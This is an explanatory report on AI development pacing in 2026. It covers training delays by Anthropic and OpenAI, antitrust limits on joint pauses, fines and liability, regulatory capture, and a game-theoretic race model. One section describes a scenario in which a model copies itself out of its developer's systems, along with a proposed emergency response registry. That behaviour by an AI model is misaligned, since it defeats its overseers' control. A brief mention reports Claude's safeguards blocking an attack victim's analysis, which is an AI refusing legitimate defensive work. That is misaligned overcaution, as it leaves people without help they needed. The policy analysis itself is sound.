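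In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses this and other choices that Amodei listed in an exchange with the campaigner Nathan Calvin, including unusually strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed \$500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the February rewrite of the safety policy. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through the choices Amodei listed, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make sacrifices for safety and still speed up AI development, and the sacrifices don't cancel out the acceleration.

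### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

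The essay announced two other restrictions. The first is a hold on the general release of new advanced models until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The second is an experimental waiting period for using new models in research.

| What Anthropic delayed or restricted | What could continue |
|---|---|
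| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Work on that model's training data, security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |
| For 14 days, using a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security research with the new model, and capability research with older ones |

The rule in the last row is less restrictive than it sounds, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does, they would lose about three days' worth of work by waiting 14 days, and 12 to 18 days' worth by waiting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The loss grows with the size of the improvement, which makes some sense for a rule meant to restrain recursive self-improvement, but the rule does little when each model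 is only slightly better than the last.

The six-week delay is a bigger concession. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year ago, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did then. But Anthropic may not lose all of that progress, since better data and more secure computers could make the training run smoother.

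Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The software blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the training start. Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough to proceed. Large projects also often run late for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished research or a shortage of chips, and a company could call such a delay a precaution.

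The best evidence that a company has changed its behavior is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, even Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real. No comparable disclosure supports the 14-day rule. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but he doesn't say that anyone will check.

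Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because funds tracking a major stock index had to buy the shares by the close. Still, the share price is little evidence that the delay was a painful sacrifice.

### OpenAI's memo and the December deadlines

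On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to begin by asking whether people can still monitor the model.

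The memo gives no numerical thresholds or date, and names nobody to enforce the limits. OpenAI did publish its own perplexity results over time, which rivals might find useful. It also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". (Nolan had reported a two-week pause at OpenAI in August, so this may be a second pause or the same one dated differently.) Brockman said in a discussion covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

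OpenAI complains in the memo that it makes such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic gives nearly the same reason for its conditional commitments. The two companies could partly reassure each other by letting the same evaluator confirm when each pause began and ended.

On 3 December officials met the Accord's six signatories, and the broadcaster CNA reported the deadlines they set. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for an independent board committee to meet and review its compliance. The deadlines make a failure easier to notice, but each company still writes the standards that its own auditor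 will apply.

### Statements, costs and duties

These promises and actions deserve different weight. A company can easily make a statement, but acting requires it to give something up, even if nobody can enforce the action. A legal duty adds consequences for going back on its word.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What holds the company to it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | The July statement; the replies to Amodei; OpenAI's proposed limits | Reputation |
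| Costly actions | The training pauses; holding back Mythos; the six-week delay; moving staff to safety work | The company has paid part of the cost, but can stop at any time |
| Binding duties | Telling the truth in a prospectus; following a framework filed under California's SB 53 | Legal penalties |

The last row covers less than it seems to. A company must describe a delay truthfully in its prospectus, but the prospectus doesn't oblige it to continue the delay. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker document for that purpose. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The Accord counts as a statement until the companies have hired their auditors, and then it will partly count as an action.

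An action is better evidence that a company cares about safety if a company that didn't care would be unlikely to take it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere, meaning that it would give up profit for safety, and not just trying to seem so. If 60% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would announce a six-week delay, the announcement should raise the outsider's estimate to 67%. If 20% of sincere companies but only 2% of insincere ones would delay for six months, a six-month delay should raise it to 91%. These percentages are invented, but the real delay looks more like the first case, because it was short and good publicity, so a company with mixed motives might have chosen it too.

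### Whether a company could slow down alone

The companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down. Each says it would slow down if it knew the others would too, which is how a player in an assurance game would reason. Sacks's challenge suggests instead that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked, but prefer to ask for rules that would also burden their competitors.

The pauses show that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks, which counts against the strongest version of the companies' explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important training in 2026 without a law or an agreement requiring it, and both were still at the frontier in November. Anthropic also dropped its old promise before the reckless competition it feared had begun.

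But Sacks's test is badly designed, because a company that failed it might be insincere or might sincerely expect a less careful rival to overtake it. Sacks himself was arguing that weekend that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. If he is right, a company's refusal to slow down alone is poor evidence of a plot. He had also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture a year earlier. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged after years of covering companies that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their fears. A person can also have both sincere fears and a commercial interest in the rules.

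The record fits a position between the two readings fairly well. In Armstrong's model, a leader can take as much care over safety as its lead allows. The companies have behaved roughly that way, giving up weeks, and once perhaps a few months, of a lead measured in months. Competition seems to limit how long a company can hold back more than whether it can hold back at all. Within that limit, the company decides how much of its lead to give up, and profit, ambition and the wish to stay in front all affect the decision. Google's case is harder to interpret because Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction, but the pauses reported that year came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google was releasing a new Gemini 4 model every week or two.

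Amodei's position combines the two readings. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". If it is only infeasible, because rivals or authoritarian states would continue, a trustworthy agreement might change his answer. If it is undesirable because the benefits of AI are too great to postpone, trust between companies would not make him want a full stop, although he might still accept a slower pace. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, but the second essay doesn't answer that question.

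## What law can change, and the danger of a cartel

Anthropic and OpenAI both say it would be easier to slow down if their rivals did too. The obvious solution is to sign an agreement, but it might be illegal in the United States.

Competition law deliberately keeps companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals that agree to charge high prices both gain, but each then has a reason to undercut the other. The law forbids the agreement because customers benefit when it fails. A joint slowdown looks similar to a court, since the companies would be agreeing to offer customers less. The case for allowing it is that the public might be better off if this agreement held.

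### When an agreement between rivals breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But some kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", and courts won't consider any justification for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

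Safety might not be a sufficient defence even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the agreement. That distinction is a little weak, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

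The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models until somebody finds a fix. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal promise to stop together carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

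The features that would make a pause trustworthy would also make it easier to attack in court. A rival in an assurance game wants a firm commitment, inspections and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer would use all three as evidence that the companies had made an agreement.

Shared safety standards are less risky than agreements to slow down. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts the two in *AI Pacing Agreements*: companies can promise to slow down collectively, or they can promise to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. Companies that share a test for biological risks can still release their models whenever they like. But a standard that takes six months to meet delays everyone's products by six months, so it can have the same effect as an agreement to slow down. Standards can also keep competitors out. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out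 that a company that helps to set a safety threshold has some influence over when a rival's model can pass it.

### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman wrote that companies shouldn't wait for legislation before strengthening their safeguards. According to *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI was already writing a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) before any training run of a certain type if it expected the run to make a model much more capable.

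The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared this cooperation to airlines helping one another with safety. The two companies' positions can be reconciled, because a company can write safety cases and share advice without a waiver, while limits on how fast everybody develops AI are much harder to defend under existing law.

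Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He said that asking for one "sure sounds like moat digging", because he thought the companies wanted barriers to protect them from challengers.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake. They still have to prove an agreement, because companies can reach the same view without promising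 each other anything. But a company's lawyers might advise against even a defensible plan, because antitrust cases can last for years and the plaintiffs in this one want triple damages.

Lawyers disagree about whether to rely on existing law, ask for official guidance or create an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Some thought existing law was enough, and one warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

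The Justice Department could provide guidance quickly through a "business review letter", which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

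An exemption passed by Congress would give more certainty. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. This would protect a company that warns its rivals about an attack, but the bill as reported doesn't cover a joint slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have sought a much broader exemption that would cover one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Constantin (2026) says in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that an American exemption would also leave the companies exposed in Europe, where there is no body to ask for a similar waiver.

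Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model passes a dangerous threshold. Companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with one another. Such a law would also cover companies that would never have signed an agreement, which matters if the least careful developer decides the outcome.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer with a careful rival gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the developer gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing gains one point in both cases, so an expected penalty of more than one point makes being careful the better choice.

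The expected penalty is the fine, $F$, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, $q$. The law therefore needs

$$qF > 4-3, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{1}{q}.$$

| Chance that a developer that rushes has to pay | The fine must be more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 |

At 25%, the fine has to be more than everything the developer earned by rushing. A start-up with no other assets couldn't pay it.

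Suppose the regulator catches half of the developers that rush and takes everything they earned. Rushing against a careful rival is now worth 2 on average, which is less than the 3 each developer gets when both are careful, so two careful developers have no reason to change. But if the rival rushes, rushing is still worth 0.5 and being careful is worth nothing. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer does best to be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too. A common minimum standard can help provide that trust if everyone knows that the same inspectors visit everyone.

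The fines under discussion in Congress look small next to the possible gains from breaking the rules. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill with penalties of up to \$1 million a day. If a company could make an extra \$1 billion by skipping a required audit and launching 90 days early, the fine would be only \$90 million, even if the company was certain to pay the maximum for all 90 days.

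A fine based on revenue grows with the company. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, so a company with \$50 billion in revenue could be fined up to \$1.5 billion. A fine that large would deter the early launch if the company thought it had more than a two-thirds chance of paying it in full. According to BestHub, a policy proposal that Anthropic published in June also tied penalties to global revenue and raised them for repeat offenders.

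A regulator with the power to block a launch doesn't have to get the size of the fine right. Blocking removes the extra revenue directly, and it works even against a company that couldn't pay a large penalty. But blocking a launch by mistake keeps a useful product from everyone who would have benefited from it.

### Why liability isn't enough

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nothing goes wrong. Liability makes the company pay after it has caused harm. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for federal legislation, argues that the common law (rules that judges develop case by case) already applies to AI, and that Congress doesn't need to create new AI liability. An advantage of relying on liability is that nobody in government has to know which precautions work best. The company has a reason to find out, because it pays if it gets them wrong.

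The approach fails when the damage is more than the company can pay. The invented company from the discussion of externalities turned down a \$1 billion precaution against a \$500 billion accident because it had only \$10 billion to lose. Making it legally responsible for the entire \$500 billion wouldn't change its decision if it owned only \$10 billion. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

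The largest AI companies are worth far more than \$10 billion, so liability can influence how they handle fairly serious accidents. Liability works less well for a small developer with a dangerous model. It would not work at all in a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed the victims and their heirs.

The law could make companies buy insurance. If the invented company had to carry \$100 billion of cover and the premium matched the insurer's expected losses, the precaution would lower the premium by 1% of \$100 billion, or \$1 billion, which is just enough to pay for the precaution. But the insurer would need to check that the company had taken the precaution, estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and have \$100 billion available to pay the claim.

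Nuclear power shows how an industry can pool part of this risk. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance for its own site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute, which brings the total to roughly \$16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. But the Act caps what the industry must pay, so it doesn't solve the problem for the worst accidents. In 2025 Ben Gil Friedman proposed that frontier AI companies share liability in a similar way.

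In his second essay, Amodei supports both liability and regulation. He wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and he doesn't think obeying a safety law should protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. The two can also support each other, since a legal safety standard would give courts a clearer idea of what reasonable care involves.

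### The law in December 2026

| Law or practice | Position in December 2026 | What it asks of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and powers to fine their developers in August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models, keep them secure, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers |
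| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| US federal practice | An executive order from June 2026, plus export controls | Let the government review models before release, officially by choice |

An amendment delayed the EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. Most of these duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay matters a lot for people who might lose a job or a loan because of a biased system. It has less effect on the dangers of frontier models, which the Act covers separately.

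Even the duties already in force are somewhat unclear. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for AI systems in use, but developers of the underlying models must also report incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that relying only on the definition's wording could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty.

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is \$1 million per violation. Because each company decides how demanding its own framework will be, the law is better at enforcing a company's commitments than at ensuring they are strict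 enough.

Federal practice is stricter than the written rules suggest. The June order asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. That month, the administration also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department had lifted all the controls on Anthropic by early July, but reserved the right to reconsider. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

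The United States has shown that it can block a frontier model without a new law. But unwritten criteria do little to build trust between competitors, because a company can't tell whether its rivals face the same test. They also make it easier for officials to favour one company, or to punish one for reasons unrelated to safety.

Congress has considered several bills that would make the rules clearer. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). An earlier draft would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that Trahan's revised outline in November would instead set a federal minimum and generally let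 states enforce laws that protect people at least as well.

A legal requirement also needs enough people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which a federal agency must evaluate each frontier model before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed the evaluation deadline, so an understaffed agency would offer little protection.

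### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a federal law that goes much further than current laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest neutral summary of his proposal.

| Proposed principle | What the law would require | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release | SB 53 and the EU AI Act cover parts of this |
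| Testing and auditing | Let agencies or licensed testers examine models, and let the government block training, internal use or release | Federal reviews are voluntary on paper; the EU can restrict a model's sale |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access like an employee's at every frontier developer | None; Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntary arrangements |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | None; Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait |
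| Pacing | Block models that pass capability thresholds unless their safeguards have improved enough | None |

The first three principles would mostly give outsiders better information and let them stop an unsafe project. The last two would limit the speed of development even at a company that had broken no other rule. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. His essay gives no numbers. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

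Mowshowitz broadly supports the proposals but doubts that the first two would constrain companies enough. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find difficult to game. Other critics think Amodei's whole approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid the need to decide how fast AI development should go, but it would still need a definition of superintelligence and somebody to check that nobody was building it.

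### After prevention fails

Most of these rules try to prevent an accident. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies do the same and neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. Each company has triggers for tightening its own safeguards, but cloud providers, power companies, hospitals and government agencies might also need to act. These organizations may not know what the company will do or which decisions it expects them to make.

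In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to make itself more capable. It isn't clear how dangerous this is. A cloud provider might wait for the developer's advice while the developer waits for the government. If everybody waits to find out who is in charge, the model has more time to spread.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to settle some of these questions in advance. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies. Companies and agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps, such as two organisations each relying on the other to shut something down. Everyone would practise the plans in regular exercises.

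Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the trigger they had set was met. If shutting down a model would cost a company \$200 million, a \$100 million bond wouldn't be enough to make it follow through. But unlike with a fine or a lawsuit, the company hands over the money beforehand, so it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt.

Other fields already do parts of this. Governments must notify the World Health Organization of certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for rating how serious an accident is. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate agreements, in which people cooperated much less when they didn't know how close they were to a dangerous threshold. AI companies face similar uncertainty about which capabilities are dangerous.

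The break-in at Hugging Face suggests what a registry could and couldn't do. OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the attack, and a filed plan can't help a company that hasn't noticed it needs one. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyse the attack because of the model's safeguards against hacking, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Companies could arrange emergency access for victims of an attack beforehand.

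Nobody has tested the registry, and Mengesha admits that companies could file impressive plans they have no intention or ability to carry out. The plans might also make everyone too confident. But a small version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. It would raise fewer antitrust concerns than a pause, since the companies would be explaining how they would handle an emergency rather than agreeing to sell less.

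### Who the rules would serve

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. Companies can gain a lot from regulation that keeps out competitors, so they lobby for it. The public loses more in total, but each person loses too little to fight back. A rule that moved \$1 billion a year from American consumers to five AI companies would be worth \$200 million to each company and cost each American about \$3.

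Stigler studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances, because trucks threatened them less there. The limits were supposed to protect roads, but they also reflected who had the most to gain.

AI rules could favour large companies without anyone intending it, because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. An audit that costs \$20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns \$50 billion, but 10% at one that earns \$200 million. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, one of the smaller developers, is among the critics in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), an article on how the leading companies' proposals could entrench them. David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference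 to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their long queues.

The American Conservative goes further and calls the plan a cartel. Frontier companies spend enormous sums on training because they fear falling behind. If everyone slowed down, they could all spend less without losing their place. The magazine compares this to a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for the government to organise companies into trade associations that would keep prices high. It also compares it to railway cartels that lobbied for published prices so that no member could secretly offer discounts.

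As the railway example shows, a cartel needs a way to catch members that cheat, just as a safety agreement does. This creates a difficulty, because an embedded evaluator who can confirm that a company hasn't secretly trained a better model would be equally useful to both.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would let the industry regulate itself. He is especially doubtful about evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around \$400,000 a year. He expects an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay to apply for one eventually, which gives the evaluator a reason not to upset the company. Bank supervision works, in his view, because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He thinks voluntary evaluators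 would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed.

Personal connections add to the worry. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that some of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties aren't evidence that METR has softened its findings, and METR has publicly called an Anthropic risk report far from adequate. But an industry-wide rule shouldn't depend on outsiders trusting people connected to one company.

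The critics disagree about what to do. Sacks wants less regulation, while Karpf wants the government to regulate more aggressively and stop letting the companies write the rules. If regulatory capture is the problem, leaving safety to the companies isn't an obvious improvement, because they would then control it completely.

### Telling a safety rule from a barrier

A company's financial interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This counters the claim that regulation must ruin an industry, but not the claim that it protects the biggest companies, because a thriving industry can still have too few competitors.

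A useful test of a safety rule is whether a newcomer that met the standard could enter the market and overtake the leaders. A freeze that kept every company at its current level would protect whoever was ahead. Capability thresholds are better, at least in theory, because any company with good enough safeguards could pass them. But they would still favour companies that could afford large safety teams, unless researchers made the safeguards cheap or the leaders had to share them.

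Which companies a law covers matters just as much. Amodei says the rules he has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) replies that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with $10^{25}$ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. Such a training run would take about 290,000 chip-days at the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip. At \$2 per chip-hour, it would cost about \$14 million, which many start-ups could afford.

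The critic has a good point about computing power, but a law may set other conditions too. According to BestHub, Anthropic's June proposal covered only developers that also had more than \$500 million in AI revenue or spent more than \$1 billion on AI research. A start-up with a \$14 million model would be exempt. Hyperdimensional's proposal similarly uses research spending to determine which developers must publish their safety practices. These thresholds protect small companies from the cost of regulation, but they would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. Lawmakers can't fully avoid this trade-off, though they could ask small developers to take a cheap initial test and impose the expensive duties only on those whose models prove dangerous.

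The government could choose auditors to keep companies from picking friendly ones. ARI (2026) proposes a system in which the government sets binding standards on a fixed schedule, accredits independent verifiers and eventually assigns one to each area of risk. The government could also issue emergency orders, which a court would promptly review. Mengesha suggests a technical panel with rotating members for the response registry, so that no company or agency could control the list of scenarios for long.

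There is good evidence from another industry that assigning auditors helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned some factories a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose readings someone else might check. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The benefit for AI might be smaller, because pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI system, but Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluator is reasonable.

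According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration has considered a different model. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. An industry body could probably hire experts more easily than a government agency, but it would also be closer to the companies it was meant to restrain.

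The government might not need a private body. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and that government assessors might work faster than a new industry of private ones. Twenty examiners at each of the five companies, paid the \$400,000 that Karpf mentions, would cost \$40 million a year in salaries.

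## Coordination between states

A national law applies to companies that operate or sell in that country, and for many harms that is enough. For example, an EU rule on hiring software protects European job applicants whatever other governments do. But an AI that helps someone make a contagious pathogen can hurt people in countries whose own developers followed every rule. Placing twenty examiners at each of five American companies would not let the United States inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou.

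Suppose five American and five Chinese developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 40%. An American law that cuts each American developer's risk to 1% lowers that chance to 26%. The same law in both countries would lower it to 9.6%.

A strict law may also slow the companies that obey it, so a government will want to know what its rival will do. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that the reason for not slowing down was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

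### Two states, four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the decision for two states. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Their choices depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead. It determines each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
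- The cost of losing control, $C$, is relative to the value of a safe win. If $C$ is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides the race.

If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets $1-W$. If the winner loses control, both states get $-C$. A winner that raced loses control 15% of the time, while one that paused never does. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{B}$, where $B = 0.15/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, racing raises an even chance of winning to 82%.

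These are one state's expected payoffs when the two are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and $\sigma$ is 0.1:

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It pauses, rival races | It races, rival pauses | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −1.08 |

When the cost is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. When the cost is 3, each does best by matching the other. When the cost is 10, each does better by pausing, even if the other races.

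The formula behind these switches is fairly simple. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

$$0.15\,(1+C) \;\ge\; W\,(1-e^{-B})\,L,$$

where $L$ is its chance of losing if both make the same choice. The left side is the average price that a racing winner pays for the 15% risk, because a catastrophe replaces a gain of 1 with a loss of $C$. On the right, $(1-e^{-B})L$ is the share of its wins that it would have lost without racing, and each of those is worth $W$. If the rival races, the right side becomes $0.85\,W(e^{B}-1)L$. That is almost four times as large here, so a state needs a much greater fear of catastrophe to pause alone.

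Leaders and followers have different values of $L$, which produces the fourth outcome. Keeping $W$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 0.1, the cost of losing control leads to these results:

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Both would pause if they trusted each other | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
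| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

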